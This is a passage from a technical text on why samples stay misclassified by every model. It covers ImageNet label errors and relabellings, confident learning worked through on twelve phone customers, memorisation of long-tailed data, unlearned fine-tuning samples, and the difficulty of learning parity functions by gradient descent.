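The share of images that survive is 6.9% with 1,000 classes and 2.3% with 200. Given these shares, the identity implies that the restriction cut the survival of wrongly labelled images from about 30% to 9%, and that of correctly labelled images from about 5% to 2%. Both fell by roughly a factor of three, so the list became shorter but the proportion of label errors in it changed little. A likely reason is that the restriction removes many of a model's possible wrong answers, and for a mislabelled image it may also remove the true class.

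ImageNet-A's builders also selected clear single-object images by hand. An annotator who checked 200 images from the finished benchmark could not decide on 60 of them and found wrong labels on 10% of the rest, a rate no higher than in ImageNet as a whole. Depending on the undecided images, the true share of wrong labels in the sample could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

### How far to trust the relabellings

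ReaL, the older relabelling, dates from 2020. It marks 15.7% of labels as wrong overall and 69% among the images that all 66 models miss, so the conclusion about the list is much the same with either relabelling. But the choice matters a great deal for individual images. The two relabellings agree on whether the label is right for 86% of images, but most of these have labels that both accept. Both reject 3,008 labels, ReImageNet alone rejects 2,402, and ReaL alone rejects 4,448, so they agree on fewer than a third of the labels that at least one rejects.

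Neither relabelling was independent of models. ReaL's raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, which describes ReImageNet, reports that its seven trained annotators saw an image-text model's top 20 predictions beside each image, along with boxes from an object detector. It acknowledges that these may have influenced them. If annotators lean towards the models' answers, they will reject too many labels on the images that every model misses, and the 61% will be too high. The bias is probably limited, because the annotators kept their own answer about half the time when the language model GPT-4o disagreed with them on difficult images.

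ReImageNet also asked for the objects a person notices on first viewing, so an original label that names something tiny in the background can count as wrong even though the object is there. The 61% is best read as the proportion of shared failures for which careful people would not list the original label.

Sometimes annotators can't tell from the image alone whether its label is wrong. One ImageNet photograph was labeled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that most people can't tell from a sidewinder. The annotators traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder".

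### Confident learning on twelve customers

Few datasets have been completely relabelled. Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) is widely used to decide which labels to check first. It needs only the recorded labels and one model's held-out probabilities, which the cross-validation has already produced.

Suppose 12 phone customers have the following records. The probabilities are invented, and the model is rather reluctant to predict that anyone will leave.

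| Recorded label | Predicted probability of leaving | Counted as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves | 0.70, 0.55 | Leaves |
| Leaves | 0.25 | Not counted |
| Leaves | 0.10 | Stays (suspect) |
| Stays | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | Stays |
| Stays | 0.30 | Not counted |
| Stays | 0.45 | Leaves (suspect) |

The method has four steps:

1. Compute a threshold for each class, which is the average probability of that class among the samples labelled with it. The four customers labelled "leaves" have an average probability of leaving of 0.40. The eight labelled "stays" have an average probability of staying of 0.85.
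2. Count a sample as a member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches more than one threshold, choose the class with the highest probability. If it reaches none, leave it out.
3. Arrange the counts in a table with the recorded label in the rows and the counted class in the columns. Samples off the diagonal are the suspects.
4. Scale each row so that it adds up to the number of samples with that label, which makes up for the samples left out.

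| | Counted as leaves | Counted as stays | Scaled to the label count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled "leaves" (4) | 2 | 1 | 2.67 and 1.33 |
| Labelled "stays" (8) | 1 | 6 | 1.14 and 6.86 |

The estimated number of wrong labels is 1.33 + 1.14, or about 2.5 of the 12.

Flagging every sample where the model's prediction differs from the label would give a different list. It would include the customers at 0.25 and 0.10 but miss the one at 0.45, because the model still predicts "stays" for that customer. But 0.45 is higher than this model's average for customers who do leave, so the "stays" label is suspicious. The separate thresholds correct for a model that is overconfident about one class or underconfident about another.

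Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones. One condition is that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the sample's true class. Another is that errors in the predicted probabilities never push a sample across a threshold.

Persistent errors are the samples most likely to violate both conditions. Annotators make more mistakes on unusual samples, and if every model is confidently wrong about a correctly labelled sample, the predicted probability of the wrong class exceeds the threshold and confident learning flags the sample. The method also assumes that every sample has one true label. In the running example, about eight samples with η = 0.99 have the less likely label, and confident learning would flag most of them even if every record were accurate.

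A flag can also point to a problem with the classes. On ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 images of missiles carried the label "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so the class definitions need fixing, and relabeling the images one at a time would not help much.

### An audit of ten test sets

In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten well-known test sets and then asked people to check the results. Five online workers looked at each flagged sample and said whether it showed the recorded class, the class the model preferred, both or neither. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five confirmed it. These are seven of the ten:

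| Test set | Flagged samples that people checked | Confirmed as errors | Estimated share of wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 75% | 10.12% |
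| AudioSet (sounds) | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

Averaged over the ten test sets, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, and people confirmed 51% of the labels flagged as errors. That share varied widely between test sets, with fewer than one in six flags confirmed on MNIST and nearly all confirmed on AudioSet.

"Error" also covers several kinds of case here. Of the 2,916 ImageNet images confirmed as errors, 597 showed both classes, 598 got no majority from the workers, and 1,721 had a majority for the other class or for neither class.

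The figures are lower bounds because nobody had checked the samples without a flag. To estimate how many problems had been missed, experts examined about one flagged and one unflagged image from each ImageNet class, spending 67 seconds per image, whereas the workers had spent 5. They found a problem with 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. There are about eight times as many unflagged images as flagged ones, so these rates imply roughly 2,250 problems among the flagged images and 7,100 among the rest, which means that only about a quarter of the problems were in flagged images.

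Most of the problems in unflagged images were extra objects alongside a correct label. Excluding those, the expert rates imply that about 9% of ImageNet images have wrong labels, which is reasonably close to ReImageNet's 11.1%. By that estimate, the flags found about a third of the wrong labels.

The audit also provides some evidence that large models learn habitual labelling mistakes. On the ImageNet images where the workers had agreed on a different label, NASNet, a large network, ranked first of 34 models on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. But a ResNet-50 had selected these images and proposed the corrections, which favours models that resemble it, so the size of the effect is doubtful.

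### Whether label errors cause shared failures

Meding and colleagues found about 7,150 ImageNet images that all 13 of their networks missed. They concluded that the pattern of shared success and failure is "amplified, but not caused, by label errors", and thought these errors had only a minor influence on the images that every model misses. That conclusion seems to contradict a list in which 61% of the labels are wrong.

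Two differences explain much of the gap. The first is how each study identified wrong labels. Meding and colleagues relied on about 5,000 flags from confident learning, whereas *Hard or Mislabeled?* had a human judgement for nearly every image. The expert review suggests that the flags missed most of the errors in the dataset. They probably missed a smaller share among shared failures, where models tend to predict a different label from the recorded one, but a missing flag is still weak evidence that a label is right.

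The models also differed in accuracy. The 13 ResNet-18 variants averaged 69%, whereas the 66 classifiers ranged from about 57% to 88%. Weaker and more similar models leave a longer list of persistent failures, and longer lists have a smaller share of wrong labels. In the newer study, one screen left 14.6% of the images, about the same share as the 13 networks left, and 38% of those images had wrong labels. If the share of wrong labels depends mainly on the length of the list, as that study found, about 38% of the original 7,150 images would have wrong labels too, a substantial minority.

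The evidence still suggests that label errors are not the whole cause. About 1.6% of the correctly labelled images were misclassified by all 66 models, far more than chance would produce. Meding and colleagues' synthetic dataset shows the same pattern, although its labels are correct by construction. Accuracy on that dataset was lowest where neighbouring classes were most alike.

A hard image can also have a wrong label, so correcting the label does not always remove the failure. *Hard or Mislabeled?* rescored the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, accepting only classes that people had found in each image. Under the new scoring, the best model was right on 26% of the images it had previously failed and wrong on 13% of those it had previously got right. In that 13%, it had matched a label for something that wasn't in the image. Its overall accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

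We can therefore expect wrong labels to be the most common single problem in a short list of failures from strong, varied models on a dataset like ImageNet. In a longer list from weaker models, they will be common but outnumbered by other failures. Knowing the proportion of wrong labels doesn't identify which images are mislabelled in either list.

### Relabelling without steering the answer

People who know that a label is under suspicion, or who see what the model predicted, may simply agree. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, compared annotators' answers with and without a suggested class. On some datasets people chose the suggested class noticeably more often when they could see it, while on a dataset of street scenes the effect was weak or absent. A procedure that avoids most of this bias looks as follows:

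1. Write down the label definition, with some borderline cases, before anyone looks at the failures.
2. Mix the persistent errors in random order with ordinary samples, with samples whose correct label is already certain, and with a few repeats.
3. Show the annotators the input and the possible classes. Hide the recorded label, the models' predictions and the reason for choosing the sample. If there are too many classes, show a short list that includes the recorded one without marking it.
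4. Have at least two people answer independently, and let them choose several classes, none, or "cannot tell".
5. Use the samples with certain labels to estimate how often the annotators make mistakes.
6. Change a label only when the annotators agree on a different one. If they disagree with each other, keep the sample as a candidate for ambiguity.
7. Score the stored held-out predictions against the new labels. A sample that still fails every model remains a persistent error.

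Step 5 can change the result considerably. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, one annotator checked images from ImageNet-Hard's other sources, such as sketches, and rejected 41% of the labels he or she could decide. Among control images, the annotator rejected none of the correct labels but accepted 4 of the 14 wrong ones. If a is the rate of rejecting correct labels and b the rate of accepting wrong ones, the corrected estimate is

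true share of wrong labels = (observed share − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0 and b = 4/14, the estimate rises from 41% to 57%. The 95% interval runs from 40% to 90% because 14 control images are too few to measure b well. This annotator saw the recorded label but no model's output. Seeing the label may be one reason the annotator accepted some of the wrong ones.

The procedure works only for labels that people can judge from the input. A customer's label records whether they left, and an annotator who guesses "stays" from the data of a customer who left will make the same mistake as the models. The company has to check these labels against their source, such as the date the account was closed. Similarly, a doctor looking at a photograph of a skin lesion can't correct a label that came from a biopsy.

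### AI judges as label checkers

Multimodal language models can do some of this checking at much lower cost. *Hard or Mislabeled?* tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and flagged a label only when both models marked it as wrong. Each model received the image and a shuffled list of classes with definitions. In the table, precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that the models flagged. The first four rows use ReImageNet as the reference for which labels are wrong, and the last two use the single annotator.

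| Images | Wrong labels by the reference | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random ImageNet images | 11% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Missed by eight classifiers | 51% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Selected by ImageNet-Hard's rule | 49% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet-Hard, images from ImageNet | 32% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-Hard, other sources | 41% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet-A | 10% | 0.33 | 0.07 |

On shared failures, a label that both AI judges flag is usually wrong, but they miss about a third of the wrong labels. Their precision was 0.86 and their recall 0.68 across the second and third rows combined. ReaL, scored against ReImageNet on the same images, had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.81. The two judges therefore matched one human relabelling about as well as another human relabelling did, though they flagged fewer correct labels and missed more wrong ones.

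The last row shows that these rates may not hold on other datasets. On ImageNet-A, the judges flagged only 1 of the 14 labels that the annotator had rejected. Nobody could have predicted this from their results on the other images, so a project that uses AI judges needs to measure them against its own sample of human labels.

Suppose the running example consisted of photographs, and 20 of its 70 persistent errors had wrong labels. At the pooled rates, the judges would flag about 14 of the 20 wrong labels, along with 5 or 6 of the 50 correct ones. The flags would be useful for deciding which samples to check first, but they would be a poor basis for changing labels automatically.

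### Why deleting the suspects is risky

Deleting every suspicious sample is quicker than checking each one, but it also removes many rare, correctly labelled samples. The false alarms in the audit by Northcutt and colleagues included a close-up of part of an antique sewing machine and an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit. Deleting every flagged image from the CIFAR-100 test set would have removed 585 label errors and 1,650 images whose labels people had confirmed. Deleting the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers misclassify would remove about 715 correctly labelled ones, including the 204 that best show what the models cannot yet recognise. In a training set, deletion also removes the few examples from which a model could have learned a rare case.

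Deleting the persistent errors also makes test results misleading. Suppose the model from the first section that misses 110 of the 1,000 samples belongs to the pool, so its misses include all 70 persistent errors. With those 70 deleted, it misses 40 of 930, an error rate of 4.3%. This is below the Bayes error of 6.3%, but the model has not improved, and the remaining samples no longer represent the customers it will be used on.

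Suppose instead that the company checks all 1,000 records against their source and finds 30 wrong labels, 20 of them among the persistent errors. The identity gives θ = 0.03 × (20/30) / 0.07, or about 29%, nearly ten times the rate in the whole dataset. Because there are only two classes, the 20 corrected labels match every model's prediction. For each of the other 10 samples, at least one model had predicted the wrong label and at least one the correct label, so correcting them creates no new persistent errors. That leaves 50 correctly labeled samples that every model misclassifies.

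## Ruling out underfitting and scarce data

After the relabelling, the running example has 50 correctly labelled persistent errors. Some of them may need only a larger model, longer training or more data, which we can test directly by supplying these and predicting the samples again. An accuracy profile shows whether a sample gets easier as models improve overall, but not which improvement helped. We can find that out with three separate sweeps. In each, we train the same kind of model many times and vary only one setting over a wide range.

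### Three sweeps and how to read them

All three sweeps use held-out predictions. For each sample and setting, we average over about 20 runs the probability the model gives the correct label. Counting correct predictions would miss a rise from 0.05 to 0.40, since the model is wrong at both values.

| Sweep | What to change | Sign that this was the problem | What can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
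| Model size | Go well beyond the largest model in the pool, and tune the training again at each size | The probability of the correct label rises with size and passes 0.5 | A large model trained with a small model's settings may do badly for that reason alone |
| Amount of data | Train on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the data, then on new records | The probability rises with each doubling | With a fixed number of epochs, more data also means more training steps |
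| Length and method of training | Train for up to ten times as many epochs, then try other optimisers and pretraining | The probability rises with longer training or under another method | Pretraining also adds data, which may include the sample itself |

The number of epochs is a poor measure of training when the dataset changes size. Attri and Guth found that as a randomly labelled dataset grows, a network can need fewer epochs to memorise the whole dataset. Training at each data size until the validation error stops falling is safer than using a fixed number of epochs.

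The shape of the curve matters as much as its last value. These invented curves for a two-class problem show four common patterns:

| Probability of the correct label as the setting increases | Likely reading |
| --- | --- |
| 0.10, 0.17, 0.26, 0.37 | One or two more steps may correct the prediction |
| 0.35, 0.27, 0.22, 0.20 | Perhaps only a fifth of the cases with this input have this label |
| 0.40, 0.46, 0.51, 0.49 | Perhaps a coin-flip sample, so a correct answer may be luck |
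| 0.04, 0.03, 0.04, 0.03 | Nothing tested so far helps |

With 50 samples and many settings, some successes will be due to luck. A model with a 10% chance of getting a sample right in each run has a 41% chance of getting it right at least once in five runs. So we should count a sample as solved only if the average probability is well above 0.5 and stays there in a second set of runs with new seeds.

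Some samples are classified correctly only when model size and data increase together. A larger network may have enough capacity to learn a complicated rule but too little data to find it, while a smaller network with more data may lack the capacity. In that case, neither the size sweep nor the data sweep reduces the error on its own. The sweeps should therefore include at least one run with the largest model, all the data and the longest training.

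### Why a flat curve is weak evidence of a limit

Suppose one of the 50 customers belongs to a kind that makes up one in 5,000 of the company's customers, and a model can classify that customer correctly only if its training data includes another of the same kind. We would expect 0.18 such customers among 900 training records. If there are none, the data sweep is flat all the way to 900, because no subset contains the missing example. We would need about 15,000 records for a 95% chance of including at least one, since (1 − 1/5,000)^15,000 ≈ 0.05. We therefore can't tell from a flat curve up to 900 records whether the sample is rare or unpredictable.

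A larger model doesn't help in this case either, because it is trained on the same 900 records. Two flat curves can therefore have the same cause.

Looking for customers similar to the misclassified one takes less data than adding records at random. If the company finds 20 and nearly all have the same label as the misclassified customer, adding them to the training data should correct the prediction. If their labels are mixed, the sample may be ambiguous. The company has to choose these customers by their inputs alone, because choosing them by label would make any sample look predictable.

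Noise can also hide a real improvement, since doubling the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only two right answers, on average, over 20 runs.

### Rare samples and the long tail

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why a dataset can contain many samples that don't closely resemble any others. He models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed close up, in foliage or in flight. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, and the distribution is long-tailed when the rare ones together make up a substantial share of the data.

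The argument assumes that a model can't predict well on a subpopulation until it has seen a member of it. In a dataset of n samples, many subpopulations will have exactly one member. If such a subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/n, memorising the label of its one sample lowers the error on new data by roughly 1/n. If it is far rarer, memorising the label has almost no benefit. One sample isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so an algorithm must memorise both kinds to get close to the lowest achievable error. It must also memorise some wrong labels for the same reason.

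In the simplest version, where all labels are correct, Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ lowest error achievable from n samples + τ₁ × expected number of single-member samples that the model fails to fit

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once in the data. His numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 samples, with the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, the best possible algorithm has an error of about 15%, and an algorithm that fails to fit those single samples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

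The Bayes error in this example is zero, because every subpopulation has one correct label. The whole 15% comes from subpopulations that are missing from the training data. Collecting more data at random would help slowly, because the value of τ₁ implies that doubling the dataset would add, on average, only about half a sample to a subpopulation that currently has one.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets. Real subpopulations overlap, and a model may learn about one bird species from another. Large classes can also contain rare samples. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) argues that atypicality defines the tail better than frequency alone, and gives the example of oddly written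 3s in MNIST, a common class.

### The memorisation score

Feldman's definition of memorisation compares models trained with and without the sample:

memorisation score = P(correct when the sample is in the training set) − P(correct when it is left out)

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. The earlier cross-validation gives a rough estimate of the score, since each configuration has 45 models that trained on a given sample and 5 that did not. If 43 of the 45 classify the sample correctly and 1 of the 5 does, the score is 0.96 − 0.20 = 0.76. With only five held-out predictions, one more correct one would lower the score to 0.56.

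By definition, models trained without a persistent error almost never classify it correctly, so its memorisation score is roughly the share of models that fit it when they train on it. That share is nearly 1 for any large network that fits its training data. A rare, correctly labelled sample therefore gets about the same score as a mislabelled sample or one whose label was an unlucky draw, and a high score does not show which persistent errors more data would fix.

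A more useful related measure is the influence of one sample on another, which is how much adding the first to the training data changes the chance that the model classifies the second correctly. If training on a persistently misclassified sample makes the model classify another sample correctly, the two probably share something the model can learn.

### What thousands of retrained networks showed

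Leaving out one sample at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. Each sample is then in about 70% of the runs and absent from the rest, so every run contributes to every sample's score. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet. In their study of scientific images, Oh and colleagues used a method that needed less computation. They removed only the hardest 5% of the training samples, assuming these are the most likely to be memorised.

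About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. Images with scores near 1 were a mixture of atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabelled ones, as expected from the definition.

The best evidence for the long-tail account comes from pairs of training and test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training images that raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images, 774 of which were paired with only one training image each. When they removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. This drop accounted for nearly all of the fall in overall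 accuracy, from 76.1% to 73.5%.

A single training image can determine whether a network classifies a particular test image correctly. This is less interesting for the strongest influences, above 0.4, which were nearly always between near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked very similar but came from different sets of photographs.

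The same approach would work on the 1,000 customers and would take a few thousand small training runs. It can only find similar customers who are already in the dataset, so finding no influence is weak evidence against scarce data, as is a flat data curve.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trained an image classifier on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few training images, and added a penalty that suppresses memorisation. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while larger classes sometimes improved. This fits the theory, but such a strong penalty may also interfere with ordinary learning from small classes.

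*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare samples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. If so, a search for samples similar to one that stays misclassified should include those that share only one of its unusual features.

*What Do Larger Image Classifiers Memorise?* (Lukasik et al., 2024) found that the memorisation score fell with model size for most training samples. For the rest, it rose, or rose and then fell. If a small and a large model both fit a sample when they train on it, a lower score for the large model means that it predicts the sample better when the sample is left out of training, so the small model was underfitting. Substitutes for the score that take less compute did not show these trends.

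### When fine-tuning leaves training samples unlearned

Large image networks usually fit every training label, but language models often don't after fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model on examples of a particular task). *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the training samples that a model still gets wrong after its training loss has levelled off. The study is useful because it tested several explanations by intervening. However, these samples are not persistent errors, since the model has trained on them.

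To score free-text answers, the researchers turned each training sample into a multiple-choice question, with the original answer as the correct option and plausible wrong answers as the others. They asked the model each question five times and counted a sample as unlearned if the share of right answers was below 0.2, which means the model never answered correctly. Across ten datasets, 15.3% of the training samples were unlearned on average.

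This figure depends on the multiple-choice format. With four options, guessing would produce at least one right answer in five attempts about 76% of the time, so the rule misses many samples that the model has not learned. It also includes samples on which the model can produce the right answer but picks a badly written alternative. The 15.3% measures how often a model consistently picks the wrong option, which may differ from how often it would write a wrong answer.

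Xue and colleagues assigned the unlearned samples to five causes and tried a remedy for each. The last column gives the range of accuracy gains across the models or datasets they tested:

| Cause | Share | Remedy | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The pretrained model lacks the necessary knowledge | 18.7% | Continue pretraining with documents about the topic, then fine-tune again | 7.9–8.7 |
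| The pretrained model confidently believes something else | 13.2% | The same, with documents about the disputed facts | 1.6–2.8 |
| Similar training samples have contradictory answers | 14.1% | Remove wrong answers and put the remaining conflicts in separate batches | 2.5–2.9 |
| Later training overwrites earlier samples | 17.4% | Shuffle the data and repeat the parts on which accuracy drops | 1.2–1.5 |
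| Training is too short for rare or complex patterns | 14.6% | Add epochs until validation performance stops improving | 1.8–1.9 |

The first row includes a clear case of a plateau that was not a limit on what the model could learn. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, training for 10 epochs instead of 2 raised the share of missing knowledge that the model learned by only 1.5 points, from 65.3% to 66.8%. Continued pretraining raised it to 82.1%. The three other datasets in this comparison showed the same pattern. Someone who had varied only the training time might have concluded that about a third of this material was unlearnable.

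The evidence for the other causes is weaker. The researchers mostly measured average accuracy, which does not show whether the samples assigned to a cause were the ones that improved. The first two causes also share a remedy, so its success doesn't show which one was responsible. The shares assigned to the causes add up to 78% of the unlearned samples, so 22% have no stated cause.

A remedy can also create new errors. When the researchers continued the pretraining of another model, OLMo2-7B, its scores fell on all six general benchmarks they reported, by between 1.2% and 8.1%. After any change in training, we should therefore rescore all 1,000 samples, not only the 50 under investigation.

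### Using a larger model to judge a smaller one

We can check whether one much larger model already predicts the sample, instead of running a full sweep. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) uses this idea to classify a smaller model's uncertainty as epistemic or aleatoric. Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Any uncertainty about the next token is epistemic after "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has only one right continuation, but much of it is aleatoric after "Vänern is", which has many reasonable ones.

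The researchers ran LLaMA models with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended. They selected tokens on which the smaller model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, about as uncertain as a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens. They treated this uncertainty as epistemic if the larger model's entropy was below 0.2, and as approximately aleatoric if the two models' entropies were about the same.

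They then trained a simple linear classifier to predict this label from the smaller model's internal activity alone. It reached an AUC of 0.93, meaning it ranked a random epistemic token above a random aleatoric one 93% of the time. The smaller model's entropy alone gave an AUC of 0.54, close to guessing. The classifier also worked on kinds of text it had not been trained on, with an AUC of 0.79 for computer code and 0.88 for a question-and-answer site.

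These results come from an easier version of the task, which leaves out tokens where the larger model is moderately uncertain. With those tokens included, accuracy fell from about 85% to 75%. A second method, which doesn't need the larger model, tested how readily the smaller one copied a suggested answer from its prompt. It reached an AUC of about 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, but did no better than guessing on the Pythia family of models.

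The main weakness is that the larger model may not have learned the relevant fact either. Ahdritz and colleagues call their high-entropy group a "catch-all" because it includes facts that neither model has learned. The rule can also make the opposite mistake, because a larger model may be confident about an unpredictable passage it has memorised. The rule also uses only confidence, and a confident prediction can be wrong.

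We know the correct label for a persistent error, so we can require the larger model to be right as well as confident. If it is both across several runs, and its training data contained no copy of the sample, the error is very likely reducible. If it fails, we learn only that this model cannot predict the sample either. Models have improved much since this experiment, so a current one would be a stronger test, but only on text written after its training data ended.

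### Extrapolating to unlimited data

Marks, Griffin and Corso (2024), in *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty and Detect Label Mistakes*, estimate how much of a dataset's difficulty would remain if the data never ran out. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. They first convert each image into a list of features with a pretrained model such as CLIP, then train one small autoencoder for each class. The difficulty of a sample x is the ratio

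χ(x) = reconstruction error of its own class's autoencoder / smallest reconstruction error of any other class's autoencoder

If the error is 0.30 for the autoencoder of the image's labeled class and 0.25 for another class's autoencoder, the ratio is 1.2, so the other class's autoencoder represents the image better. This may mean the label is wrong or the image is close to a class boundary.

Because the autoencoders train in seconds, the researchers could repeat the procedure with different numbers n of samples per class. They fitted the average ratio over the dataset with the curve

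χ̄ₙ = (χ̄_∞ n^1.808 + γ₁) / (n^1.808 + γ₂)

where χ̄_∞ is the value for unlimited data, and γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted separately for each dataset. For CIFAR-10, the fitted values give 0.968 at 100 samples per class, 0.852 at 1,000 and 0.841 in the limit. The difference between the current value and the limit estimates the contribution of scarce data, which by this measure is nearly gone at 1,000 images per class.

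The curve fitted eight datasets well, with an average R² of 0.986. But it describes small autoencoders working on fixed features, and it can level off while a larger classifier would still benefit from more data. The limit also includes the complexity of the class boundaries, so it isn't a Bayes error. MNIST's limit of 0.857 is slightly higher than CIFAR-10's, although MNIST has the highest published accuracy of the 19 datasets in the study.

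The extrapolation is also made for a whole dataset, not for single samples. Marks and colleagues calculate χ for individual samples, but they don't fit a curve to each one, and the individual values depend considerably on the features. On CIFAR-10, two pretrained models' rankings of the samples had a correlation of only 0.46. The method can help a company decide whether to collect more data, but it can't show which persistent errors the new data would remove.

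To rule out scarce data, the company has to collect more data and predict the samples again. Suppose that larger models and longer training correct 5 of the 50 persistent errors, and that the records of 20,000 more customers correct another 9, leaving 36. The new records had a 98% chance of including at least one customer of a type that makes up one in 5,000 customers, but only an 18% chance if the type makes up one in 100,000. A few of the 36 may therefore still be rare cases.

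## When labels follow a rule that standard training cannot find

In the running example, 36 customers remained misclassified despite larger models, longer training and more data. Some of these customers may still be predictable, because labels can follow an exact rule that standard training never finds. In that case the Bayes error is zero, yet the trained network does no better than guessing.

### Parity, a rule with no partial credit

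Suppose each input is a string of 20 random bits. Someone has secretly chosen some of the 20 positions, and the label is 1 if the bits at those positions add up to an odd number and 0 otherwise. This rule is called a parity. The input fully determines the label, so η(x) is always 0 or 1 and the Bayes error is zero. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets of positions.

Parity is hard to learn because a model that uses a nearly correct subset of the positions does no better than guessing. Suppose the hidden subset is positions 2, 5 and 11, and a model uses only 2 and 5. Flipping bit 11 always changes the label but never the model's answer, so the model is right on exactly one of every two inputs that differ only in that bit, or 50% overall. The same argument works for any two different subsets, since at least one position belongs to one and not the other. If we write the labels as +1 and −1, the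 product of two different parities averages zero over all inputs, so they are uncorrelated.

Learning methods usually start from a rough guess and improve it, but here every wrong guess is equally bad. Looking at similar inputs doesn't help either. If the hidden subset has ten positions, half of the 20 inputs that differ from x in one bit have the opposite label, about as many as if the labels were coin flips.

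### Why gradients carry almost no signal

Networks normally learn by gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the weights alters the loss fastest, and moves the weights so that the loss falls. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that for parities the gradient hardly depends on the hidden subset. For squared loss, the argument has three steps:

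1. The hidden parity h affects the gradient only through the average of h(x) × ∂p(x)/∂w, where p is the network's output and w its weights. This is the correlation between the labels and the network's sensitivity to its weights.
2. Because the parities are uncorrelated, the squares of these correlations, added up over all 2ᵈ parities on d bits, cannot exceed G², the average squared size of ∂p/∂w.
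3. The average over the possible hidden subsets is therefore at most G² divided by 2ᵈ.

variance of the gradient across hidden subsets ≤ G²/2ᵈ

With 20 bits, the gradient typically differs from one hidden subset to another by at most about G/1,024. A gradient computed from n examples has a sampling error of very roughly G/√n, so detecting that difference would take about a million examples, which is also the number of possible inputs. With 30 bits, it would take about a billion. The bound holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't avoid the problem.

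In one experiment, a network had to learn the parity of an unknown subset of its input bits. It had one hidden layer with ten units per input bit, more than enough to represent the parity of any subset. Its accuracy fell as the number of bits grew, and at around 30 bits it stayed at chance throughout training. The difficulty comes from not knowing which bits determine the label. When the label is the parity of all the bits, a suitable recurrent network can solve the problem.

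The bound describes the gradient at one setting of the weights, but a result about statistical queries covers whole training runs. A statistical-query algorithm uses only averages over the distribution, such as how often the label is 1 when bit 3 is 1, and never sees individual examples. Each average it receives may be off by up to a tolerance τ. Gradients are averages of this kind, so *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) applies a result by Michael Kearns from the 1990s to gradient methods. Kearns showed that a statistical-query algorithm can't learn parities if both its number of queries and the precision of the answers grow only polynomially, that is, no faster than some fixed power of the number of bits.

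In the proof, every query returns the average it would have if the labels were coin flips. Because parities are uncorrelated, that answer is within τ of the truth for all but at most 1/τ² subsets, so one query rules out at most 1/τ² of them. With τ = 0.01, that is 10,000 subsets per query. The bound means little for 20 bits, where the algorithm might need only about 105 queries, but for 60 bits it needs more than 100 trillion.

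The size of the hidden subset also matters. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), statistical-query algorithms can't do much better than trying every subset of the right size. Twenty bits have 190 subsets of size two but 184,756 of size ten, so ordinary training can find parities over small subsets but soon fails as the subsets grow.

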